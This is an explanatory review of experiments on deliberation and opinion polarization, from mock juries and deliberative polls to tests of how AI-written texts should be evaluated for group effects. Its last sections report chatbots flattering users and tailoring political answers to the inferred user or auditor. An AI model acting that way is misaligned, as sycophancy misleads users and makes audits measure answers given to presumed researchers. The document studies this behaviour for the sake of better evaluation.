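The largest of the classic experiments was about money. For *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed over 500 mock juries of about six people each. Jurors first judged a case alone and then deliberated.

The juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured beforehand. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most generous member had wanted. Juries that started with low figures also tended to go up, so this wasn't ordinary group polarization. Schkade and colleagues attributed the increase to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that in a jury room it is easier to argue for a higher award than for a lower one.

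When jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, deliberation followed the classic pattern of raising high ratings and lowering low ones. The apparent effect of discussion therefore depended on the scale, even though the task was much the same. Likewise, an AI text about carbon taxes might appear to polarize people if they rate their support from 0 to 100, but to push everyone upwards if they name a tax in dollars.

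Rhetorical asymmetry also affects whether a text is balanced. Suppose a chatbot gives four arguments for punishing a company and four against. If the arguments for punishment are easier to say aloud and harder to oppose without seeming callous, people will use them more in discussion, even though a rater would call the text fair. The rater can count the arguments but would struggle to predict which ones people will want to repeat in front of others.

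Discussion also made the juries' dollar awards more erratic. Each jury's six members did not cancel out each other's odd judgments on a scale with no upper limit.

### Like-minded citizens in Colorado

Myers and Bishop studied students. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie's *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) came closer to ordinary political life. It studied 63 adults from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussions. Sunstein (2009) later used the study as one of his examples of the power of polarization in everyday life.

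The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. The two cities' views ended up further apart, while people within each group agreed with each other more than before.

Those last two results may seem to conflict, but they follow from how variance works. The variance of a whole population is the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the groups' averages. The numbers below are invented and describe two groups of equal size:

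| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the liberal group | 35 | 25 |
| Average of the conservative group | 65 | 75 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 15 | 8 |
| Standard deviation of everyone together | 21.2 | 26.2 |

Someone who watched either group alone would see its members settling their differences, and would have to compare the groups to see the population dividing. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) calls the first process "homogenization" and treats it as a separate effect from polarization. An evaluation that measured only the dispersion of views inside each discussion group would show a text bringing people together and miss the division between groups.

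The Colorado study is vivid but small, and the number of separate groups matters more than the number of people in judging its size. It had no comparison group that thought about the issues without discussing them. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to like-minded or mixed groups, so they couldn't show that like-mindedness caused the shift, which other experiments have tested directly.

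### Mixed groups

The strongest early evidence on group composition comes from two experiments by Vinokur and Burnstein, in which opposing camps within a group moved closer together after discussion. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that the movement among the 455 undergraduates was "massive". The same discussions also produced ordinary group polarization, a shift in the group's average further in the direction it already leaned, but this effect was small by comparison. For instance, if one camp starts at 40 and the other at 80, they might end at 62 and 68, which brings the camps much closer and raises the average from 60 to 65. An evaluation that used only mixed groups would probably understate the risk, since friends and relatives often share political views.

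The camps also converged less on popular topics. This fits the persuasive-arguments theory, since people have already heard most of the arguments about a familiar issue. Most subjects that evaluators call sensitive, such as abortion and gun control, are familiar in this way, so a test limited to them could miss the cases where a text has the most influence.

Comparison with a rival group can also affect how discussion changes a group's views. In a 1990 experiment, Hogg, Turner and Davidson had groups compare themselves with rival groups while discussing risky choices. Groups with a risk-taking rival became more cautious, and groups with a cautious rival became more willing to take risks. Groups between a risk-taking rival and a cautious one stayed near their original average, as self-categorization theory predicts.

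### Rules for discussion

If like-mindedness were enough to polarize people, every conversation among political allies would be a hazard. Several experiments from Finland suggest otherwise.

In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund and colleagues used a survey to find people with permissive or restrictive attitudes towards immigration. They randomly assigned each person to a like-minded group or to a mixed group with four people from each side. The discussions followed the procedures of organized citizen forums, and the like-minded groups did not polarize.

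It was still unclear whether the rules or something else about the study had prevented polarization, so Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019) varied the rules in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* Like-minded groups that talked freely became more extreme, while those that followed discussion rules did not.

*Samtal om svenskan* (2018), a closely related article by the same team, describes what the rules involved. Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues had 187 Finnish speakers discuss the status of Swedish, Finland's other national language. The issue was topical, and 73% of respondents to the recruitment survey wanted the study of Swedish at school to be voluntary. The researchers sorted participants by their initial opinion. Half the groups talked without guidance, and half had a moderator and a set of rules. Under the rules, everyone was to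 have a chance to speak, and participants were to listen respectfully, stay open to other views and give reasons that others could weigh. The moderator stayed neutral and stepped in only if the conversation stalled, lost its focus or broke the rules. In groups where everyone agreed, the moderator also had to encourage participants to question their own arguments and remember that people outside the room might reasonably disagree.

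The results were similar. Free discussion tended to make opinions more extreme, and the moderated format limited this. People were sorted by their first answers, and those who happen to give an unusually strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. This should affect both kinds of group equally, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Lindell and colleagues tested the rules and the moderator together, so their experiment can't show which one caused the effect. This matters because a chatbot in a group conversation could easily display rules, but it would be harder for it to act as a neutral moderator whom people trust. Most conversations about AI output have neither rules nor a moderator. An evaluator who hires a moderator to keep test groups on topic may therefore remove the effect the test is meant to detect.

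### Partisan crowds

In the experiments described so far, people exchanged arguments as well as positions. Becker, Porter and Centola studied what happens when people exchange only numbers. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Democrats and Republicans estimated the answers to factual questions on which the two parties tend to disagree. They then saw the average estimate of other people in their network and could revise their own. In some networks, everyone belonged to the same party.

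Estimates in these one-party networks became more accurate rather than more extreme, and the gap between the parties shrank, although the two sides never communicated.

This is possible if people with accurate beliefs are more confident in them. Suppose the true answer is 50. Four Republicans guess 50, 60, 70 and 80, and four Democrats guess 20, 30, 40 and 50. The party averages are 65 and 35, a gap of 30. Everyone then sees their own party's average. The person in each party who guessed 50 keeps that guess, and the other three move halfway to the average. The Republicans end up at 50, 62.5, 67.5 and 72.5, and the Democrats at 27.5, 32.5, 37.5 and 50. The party averages are now about 63 and 37, and the gap has fallen to about 26. Further rounds would narrow it more.

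The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of a stubborn colleague who pulls a group to one end of the scale, but here the stubborn people's answers are close to the truth, so they pull both parties towards it. Questions of value have no true answer to pull people towards, and the people least willing to move may hold the most extreme views.

According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker also warned that participants were motivated to be accurate and that groups trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. People who repost a chatbot's answer to embarrass their opponents are trying to stir up controversy. The study is good evidence that contact with like-minded people doesn't always polarize, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of argument, because participants couldn't argue. An evaluation that let people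 see each other's ratings of an AI text but not discuss it might produce similarly reassuring results.

### Groups that respond like individuals

Kertzer and colleagues come closest to the full four-way comparison in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). They varied the wording of a text and then compared how strongly it affected people who decided alone and people who decided together. They ran three experiments on biases that can make leaders more warlike:

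- **Risk and losses.** Participants chose between responses to an epidemic. The text described the outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost, and people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss.
- **Hostile intent.** Participants read about a military incident and judged whether the other side had meant it. The number of deaths varied.
- **Proposals from an adversary.** Participants evaluated a proposal that came either from their own side or from the adversary, with the same content.

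The study included 760 people who decided alone, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing from advisers. The groups talked in online chatrooms. Both types of group were about as biased as individuals, with no significant reduction in either. Having more diverse members did not reduce the biases, but diverse groups were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

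In the earlier formula, let one wording stand for the AI text and the other for the control. The effect of the wording on groups, minus its effect on individuals, was close to zero. For these materials, testing people one at a time would have predicted group behavior well, so single-reader evaluations can be useful for some social questions. The result also suggests that discussion wouldn't have corrected a bias that a single-reader test had detected.

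Discussion had little effect here, though it has a large effect in like-minded groups. One likely reason is that everyone in a group read the same short scenario, so members had few separate facts to pool, as in the first row of Stasser and Titus's table. The wording also pushed most readers in the same direction, whatever their politics. Discussion would have more room to change the result if a text pushed liberals one way and conservatives the other. Single-reader tests are therefore probably most reliable for framing effects and similar biases in short, self-contained texts, and least reliable for texts that supply material for an existing argument.

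The result has limits even for framing. Kertzer and colleagues measured decisions, so a group could have reached the same decision as an individual while its members' views moved further apart. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that there was none. If each sample was split evenly between two wordings and the choice was close to 50–50, a rough calculation puts the margin of error for the difference between the effect on groups of equals and the effect on individuals at about 12 percentage points. So if framing shifted individuals' choices by 20 points, it could have shifted groups' choices by 10 or 30 without the experiment clearly showing the difference. The study already used far more groups than most of the classic experiments, and an interaction-level evaluation would probably need even more to detect small effects.

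A later experiment by some of the same researchers did find a difference. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was. According to the summary in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), groups initially judged the adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and they revised their judgments less when new information arrived. The 2026 paper also repeats the earlier biases experiments with simulated participants.

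This difference could matter when a chatbot gives a misleading summary and then corrects it. In a single-reader test, most people might accept the correction and return to their original view, so the system would pass. A group that has already discussed the summary and agreed on an interpretation may be slower to give up that interpretation. None of the experiments described here tested an AI's correction, but a simple experiment could give individuals and groups the same summary and correction, and have the groups talk in between.

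## Deliberative polls and other organized discussions

A deliberative poll is a survey that a random sample of citizens answers before and after a long, organized discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. The polls are useful for testing a text because every participant receives the same balanced briefing and then discusses it with others. Their results differ from those of the classic laboratory experiments, in which discussion usually made groups more extreme.

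### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. An advisory committee with a range of views checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.
2. A random sample of citizens answers a survey before seeing any of the materials.
3. The participants meet, usually over a long weekend, and the organizers assign them at random to small groups.
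4. In each group, a moderator who gives no hint of a personal opinion takes people through the arguments for and against each proposal. The group also agrees on questions for experts.
5. Panels of experts who disagree with one another answer those questions in front of all the participants.
6. The participants answer the survey again in private.

The groups never vote or try to reach a joint decision. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and doesn't join any discussion.

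Comparing participants with this control group shows the combined effect of the briefing, experts and conversation. Isolating the discussion-dependent effect would also require a group that reads the briefing and talks to nobody. According to Fishkin and colleagues, a few earlier polls did separate the parts, and people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. A single-reader test of those briefings would therefore have found almost no effect, although the full event changed opinions considerably.

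### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a deliberative poll in Dallas called America in One Room. It is still a standard example in debates about polarization, and Bzdek (2026) returned to it in *Can deliberation save democracy?*. The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people from the same national survey panel answered the same questions.

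Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that divided the parties sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. After the weekend, the party averages were closer together on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues counted 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one on a proposal that both parties ended up favouring. The parties became significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, where they had disagreed less at the start.

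The averages for five of the 26 proposals show what kind of movement this was:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
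| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On each of these issues, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap usually shrank because one party moved further. On refugees, for instance, Democrats became more extreme while Republicans crossed the midpoint. On DACA, the simple average of the two parties rose from 6.7 to 7.7, further in the direction it already leaned, which is group polarization even though the partisan gap shrank.

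Participants also came to like the other party more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed. People who had given the most extreme answers on policy warmed the most, although the most extreme group of Republicans had only ten people.

The control group makes it unlikely that the narrowing came from events in the news or from answering the survey twice. But people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics with strangers may be more open to persuasion than people who only fill in a questionnaire.

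The changes in opinion don't seem to have lasted. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research center, reports three further surveys in late 2020 and calls the depolarization short-term. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that people eventually went back to their old views but remained more engaged in civic life. Fishkin and colleagues note that some effects faded while others persisted, such as a difference in voting intention more than a year later. A test that stopped on the last day of the event would have missed the fading.

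### What happens when people are only asked twice

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), which analyses two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 poll had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. It asked 71 questions about bullying and safety in virtual worlds. The 2023 poll had 1,529 participants in four countries and a control group of 1,094. It asked 44 questions about generative AI. An automated moderator ran the small groups and limited each speaker's turn to 45 seconds.

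Opinions converged in the control groups, even though people in them saw no briefing and did not meet anyone. The variance of their answers fell on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 43 of the 44 in 2023. This is panel conditioning, a change in people's answers caused by being surveyed twice.

This convergence probably happened because the first survey prompted people to think about unfamiliar questions, or because they answered more carefully the second time. Random error doesn't easily explain it. Someone who ticks 10 by accident will probably give a lower number next time, but someone else will make the same mistake in the second survey, so the overall spread should stay about the same.

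Panel conditioning can reverse the apparent result of a study. These are the changes in variance on the median question:

| Poll | People who deliberated | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| 2023 | −9.3% | −5.8% |

When the results are compared with a control group, the 2022 discussions appear to have left people slightly more divided than they would otherwise have been, and only the 2023 discussions brought them closer. Without that comparison, both polls would seem to show that discussion brings people together.

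The changes also differed widely between questions, which the median doesn't show. In 2022, variance among people who deliberated rose on 28 questions (39%) and fell on the other 43. The changes varied about three times as much from question to question as they did in the control group. Since the two groups were nearly the same size, sampling error can't account for most of that difference. In 2023, variance rose on only four questions and fell on 40. Views could therefore converge on one question and diverge on another even with the same platform and automated moderator, so a text that passes a discussion test on one topic may fail on another.

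### Who agrees with whom

Variance does not show whether the same people are still at the extremes. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, usually written as τ (tau). It takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher answer in the first survey also did so in the second:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

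τ is 1 if nobody changes places, −1 if the order reverses completely, and about 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first.

Suppose five people rate a proposal before a discussion, and consider two ways it could turn out:

| Person | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Eli | 9 | 7 | 6 |

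Both outcomes contain the numbers 3 to 7, so the average stays at 5 and the standard deviation halves. In outcome A, opinions have moved towards the middle and everyone has kept their place in the order. All ten pairs are in the same order as before, so τ is 1. In outcome B, four pairs have switched: Ana now supports the proposal more than Ben and Dev do, and Carla supports it more than Dev and Eli do. The other six pairs have kept their order, so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Outcome A could be simple conformity, whereas in outcome B some people seem to have changed their minds about the proposal.

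Deliberation reshuffled people more than answering twice did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The effect was consistent but small. In 2022, the median τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 in the control group, which means that about 38 in every 100 pairs of people switched order after deliberating, compared with 35 in the control group. In 2023, the medians were 0.327 and 0.385, or about 34 pairs compared with 31. Because roughly a third of pairs switched even without discussion, a researcher without a control group could easily mistake ordinary instability in survey answers for a change of mind.

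Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their positions. People with extreme opinions also moved towards the average slightly more than those in the control group did. But both results could also have occurred because a long discussion of unfamiliar proposals made people's answers less stable. A third survey some weeks later would help to distinguish between these explanations, because only real changes of mind should persist.

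Someone testing an AI text would find it useful to measure τ as well as variance. If opinions spread out and τ stays high, the text has probably pushed people further apart along existing divisions. If τ falls as opinions spread out, people disagree more, but the old camps have partly broken up.

### Which arguments went with a change of opinion

Goyal and colleagues used a third poll, held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions, to see what people responded to. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, including a national popular vote for president and a wealth tax. Language models rated 6,232 statements from the transcripts on whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether the statement was new to the discussion, and whether it offered examples or anecdotes as justification.

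Groups moved towards the side that more of their members' statements favoured. Average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more, on the scale from 0 to 10, in a group whose average statement was halfway between neutral and supportive than in one whose average statement was neutral. The pattern was a little weaker, but still clear, among people who said nothing about the proposal.

Support was also associated with a larger shift when speakers justified it more. At an average level of justification, each one-point rise in support (on a scale from 0 to 2) was associated with a shift of 1.6 points. With justification one point higher on its five-point scale, the shift was about 2.1 points. Novelty made no significant difference.

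The result for novelty is weak evidence against persuasive-arguments theory, which holds that people shift because they hear arguments they didn't know. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect almost as large as the one for justification. The models also measured only whether a statement was new to the conversation, and listeners might already have read it in the briefing or thought of it themselves.

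This evidence doesn't show that justified statements caused the shifts. The poll had no control group, and people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly. The data on silent participants partly address this concern, since their own statements can't have affected the rating, but they had read the briefing too. If the pattern is causal, an AI text with two memorable examples could affect a later conversation more than one with ten bare arguments, because people would repeat the examples.

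### Eighty studies of discussion

Studies of discussion have found mixed effects on polarization. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 studies, ranging from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Discussion increased polarization in 29 of them and reduced it in 31. The rest found no effect or no clear direction.

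The results were less evenly split once the reviewers sorted the studies by type:

| Type of study | Number of studies | Polarization rose | Polarization fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 11 | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups | 42 | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56% | 16% |
| Political science | 39 | 35% | 59% |
| Social psychology | 19 | 58% | 16% |

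Facilitators and mixed groups both appear protective, but the table can't separate their effects, because political scientists tend to use both, along with briefings and random samples, while social psychologists tend to study short, unguided conversations. Researchers in each field may also be more likely to publish the results they expect. The review counted studies without weighting them by size, so a small classroom exercise counts as much as a national poll. Of the 80 studies, 71 measured opinions only immediately after the discussion. Given what happened after America in One Room, some of the reductions probably faded.

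Discussion seemed better at reducing hostility than at reducing disagreement. Affective polarization fell in 54% of the 24 studies that examined it, while polarization of opinions fell in 34% of the 53 that examined it.

### The Finnish enclaves, compared with their control group

Separating the effect of group composition from that of moderators and briefings takes an experiment that changes only one of them. The Finnish experiment on immigration did this by giving like-minded and mixed groups the same briefing, the same rules and the same kind of moderator. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, an early version of the study, report the full averages. The scale runs from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour), and 207 people took part in the discussions:

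| | Opponents | Supporters | Gap between the camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 5.05 → 5.73 | 10.44 → 10.73 | 5.39 → 5.00 |
| Mixed groups | 4.33 → 6.12 | 9.95 → 9.90 | 5.62 → 3.78 |
| Control group, no discussion | 4.21 → 4.70 | 10.06 → 9.55 | 5.85 → 4.85 |

Grönlund and colleagues mainly compared each group's answers before and after the discussions. By that measure, even opponents of immigration who talked only to each other became more tolerant, and the experiment showed no systematic polarization.

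The control group suggests a less reassuring conclusion, because its two camps moved a full point closer without any discussion. Part of this was probably the usual softening of strong first answers, which should have affected the discussion groups too. But the camps in the like-minded groups moved only 0.4 points closer, so they ended up about 0.6 points further apart than those in the control group. The camps in the mixed groups ended up about 0.8 points closer than those in the control group.

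Most of the difference for like-minded groups comes from the supporters, who became slightly more favourable while supporters in the control group became less favourable. The estimate is uncertain because only five groups consisted entirely of opponents. But it fits the older laboratory findings better than the before-and-after figures do.

The share of correct answers to factual questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63% overall, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. What people learned from the briefing therefore doesn't explain why opinions moved differently in the two kinds of group. Opponents also moved further towards tolerance if their group included an immigrant.

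It would also have been hard to predict which individuals would become more extreme. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) compared participants in a Finnish experiment on immigration whose views became more extreme with those whose views became more moderate. The two sets did not differ in their social background or in their cognitive and emotional profiles. An evaluator therefore probably couldn't screen individual readers for such traits instead of running the discussion.

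### The dispute between Sunstein and Fishkin

Sunstein has long argued that discussion normally leads to polarization, and in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) he called this a law. In *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002), he described the shift towards the extreme as predictable and warned that it casts doubt on deliberation even in some democratic settings. He attributes the shift mainly to a one-sided pool of arguments and to people's wish to compare well with others in their group.

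Fishkin and his frequent co-author Robert Luskin reply that a well-designed discussion removes both causes. A balanced briefing, a moderator and a mixed group widen the pool of arguments. Private questionnaires and the ban on voting reduce the pressure to please the group.

The largest test of their reply is *Deliberative Distortions*, in which Luskin, Fishkin and two colleagues examined 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 cases of one small group discussing one issue. If Sunstein's law applied, most groups should have moved towards the extreme they were already nearer to, but only 45% did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average movement was a tiny 0.022 in the moderate direction. The average person's answer changed by 0.2, so the small average movement wasn't simply due to people keeping their original views.

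The article credits three features of the polls: participants don't have to reach a decision together, they don't reveal their final positions to each other, and random assignment keeps the groups mixed. It is less convincing when it suggests treating the absence of strong polarization as a rough sign that a discussion was truly deliberative. If researchers applied that test strictly, they could never find that deliberation strongly polarizes people, because any discussion that did so would not count as deliberation.

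Sunstein (2000) accepted that groups in Fishkin's polls do not systematically polarize and attributed this to their unusual setting, particularly the materials on each issue. Both sides expect ordinary conversation among like-minded people to polarize them, and both think the polls' design prevents this. They disagree mainly about whether the polls or everyday conversations show what deliberation is like.

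Sunstein's law and the headline result of America in One Room are also partly about different things. The law concerns a group's average, while the result concerns the gap between two parties. Both can hold for the same discussion, as the DACA figures show.

The polls can't settle which feature of the design does the work, because every participant gets all of them. Other evidence helps with some:

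- **Mixed groups.** The Finnish averages suggest that these matter even when the briefing, rules and moderators are the same.
- **Rules and moderators.** The experiments in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* and by Lindell and colleagues support the case for rules, but how much a moderator adds is still unclear.
- **Balanced briefings.** These seem to do little for people who only read them. They may still help by giving a group opposing arguments to discuss, but the comparisons described here don't isolate that effect.

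No single feature appears to be enough. The Finnish supporters of immigration had a briefing, rules and a moderator, but still moved slightly further towards their own side. The 2022 online poll had all the features, and the spread of participants' opinions still grew on 39% of the questions.

### One briefing, different results

A text therefore has no fixed effect on polarization that a single test could establish. Compared with no discussion, the Finnish briefing seems to have been associated with a narrower gap in mixed groups and a wider one in like-minded groups. The experiments on rules suggest that this contrast would have been larger if the like-minded groups had talked freely.

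An AI developer would have good reason to worry if people became more divided after discussing one of its summaries even in a deliberative poll. But finding no increase in division there would be weak evidence about what happens in a family group chat, where everyone can see who agrees with whom.

Comparing the AI summary with a human-written one in the same poll wouldn't solve this problem. A moderator who makes sure every argument is heard could correct a slant in either text, so the two might look equally harmless. Without the moderator, people might repeat only the most vivid points, and a difference between the texts could appear. A developer could check by giving each text to moderated and unmoderated groups, including both like-minded and mixed groups of each kind. This requires eight combinations, plus people who read each text alone.

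## Experiments on people who talk to an AI alone

In most experiments on AI and opinion, each participant chats with a model alone and rates their views before and after. These experiments can't measure effects that depend on people discussing AI output with each other, but they can serve as population-level evaluations if researchers also report the spread of opinions. One recent experiment reported this spread and compared its results with those of deliberative polls.

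### DeliberationBench

It is hard to judge whether an AI's influence on political opinion is good or bad without first deciding which opinions are right. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to avoid this problem in *DeliberationBench* by using deliberative polls as a standard. In these polls, citizens study an issue and discuss it with people who disagree, and the researchers reasoned that the resulting changes of opinion are legitimate. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction, that counts in its favour.

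The experiment used 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots, taken from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including America in One Room. Each of the 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. About three-quarters of them then discussed that topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest chatted with one of the same models about travel. The models had almost no special instructions, because the aim was to test their ordinary behaviour. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and participants then rated the proposals again.

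Proposals whose average support had risen in a poll also tended to gain support after the chats, both on US policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbot design (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were no real link. Chats about travel showed no such link, so the link probably came from discussing the topic. The six models had very similar effects.

The spread of opinions, however, grew after the chats, whereas it had shrunk in the polls:

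| Change on a scale from 0 to 10 | Deliberative polls | Chats with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, US policy | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, chatbot design | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Partisan gap | −0.31 | +0.03 |

A test that measured only averages would have passed these models. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A poll might move their ratings to 4, 5, 6 and 7, and separate AI chats might move them to 2, 4, 7 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 1.1 after the poll and rises to 2.7 after the chats. The real changes were much smaller. If the standard deviation started at about 3, an increase of 0.11 is less than 4%.

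The chats may not have caused the increase. Hewitt and colleagues found a statistically significant increase when they compared answers before and after the chats (p < 0.01), but the difference between these participants and the control group, who talked about travel, was not significant (p = 0.07). The control group had only about 85 people per topic, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size. The result justifies a larger test but doesn't establish that chatting with an AI spreads opinions out.

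The contrast with the polls is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The questions on chatbot design came from the 2023 poll on generative AI, in which opinions converged even in the control group, so panel conditioning probably explains some of the fall in dispersion. But the people who chatted with an AI also answered the same questions twice, which makes it more surprising that their opinions did not converge.

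It is unclear what kind of change the increase represents. The partisan gap hardly moved, so people did not simply spread out along party lines. The chats may have strengthened the views people already held. They may also have helped people near the midpoint make up their minds, which Kuhn and Lao did not count as genuine polarization in their work on the death penalty. Reporting the change separately for people who started out neutral would help distinguish these two effects.

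### Different answers for different users

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users, might explain why the chats did not reduce polarization. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A chatbot may therefore not push back on a person's policy views as a political opponent would. The experiment did not test this explanation. For it to be right, chatbots would have to respond differently to people with different politics, and those responses would have to move people's views further apart.

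Audits with simulated users provide strong evidence that chatbots respond differently to people with different political views. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. They argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

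After each conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. It gave centrist and liberal users a plain "no" more than 85% of the time. It gave the most conservative users a plain "no" only about 60–70% of the time, and otherwise tended to give them a softer answer, such as that there is no credible evidence of widespread fraud. Both answers are accurate, so a rater who saw only one of them would probably pass it, and would notice the difference only by comparing the answers different users received.

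ChatGPT and Grok varied their answers much less on climate change and hardly at all on vaccines. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most real people do. The simulated users also had instructions to persuade the chatbot, which is probably more pressure than a typical user applies.

A larger audit shows how much the pattern depends on the product. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and varied the user's political identity. All six adapted to the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and most held firm on climate change and Nazism. They differed widely on abortion. On a scale from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's average answer ranged from 4.8 for strong conservatives to 8.4 for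 strong liberals. Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else.

Timoneda points out that systems that behave differently can have the same average score. A system that always declines to answer, which auditors often score as neutral, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer, and one that agrees with each user could all average 5. An evaluator who relies on averages could therefore miss differences both in what a model tells different people and in what those people believe afterwards.

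An audit can also mislead if it leaves out who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The figure fell to 14–43% when the prompt came from a self-described conservative Republican. It rose only to 85–93% for a self-described progressive Democrat, perhaps because it had less room to rise.

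Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to describe the person behind the unmarked questions, and 94% of the responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. A standard bias test may therefore measure the answers a model gives to presumed researchers, which are a poor guide to what two politically opposed neighbours will read.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT tailored its answers to political views stored in its memory of earlier conversations and in the user's saved instructions, even on unrelated questions, so users don't have to state their politics each time. People can also choose a chatbot that shares their politics. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 89% of liberals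 picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one.

### Whether flattery makes people more extreme

It is less certain that these differences drive people apart. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while conversations with chatbots that challenged their views had the opposite effects. The one-sided selection of facts caused the increase in extremity, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarizing.

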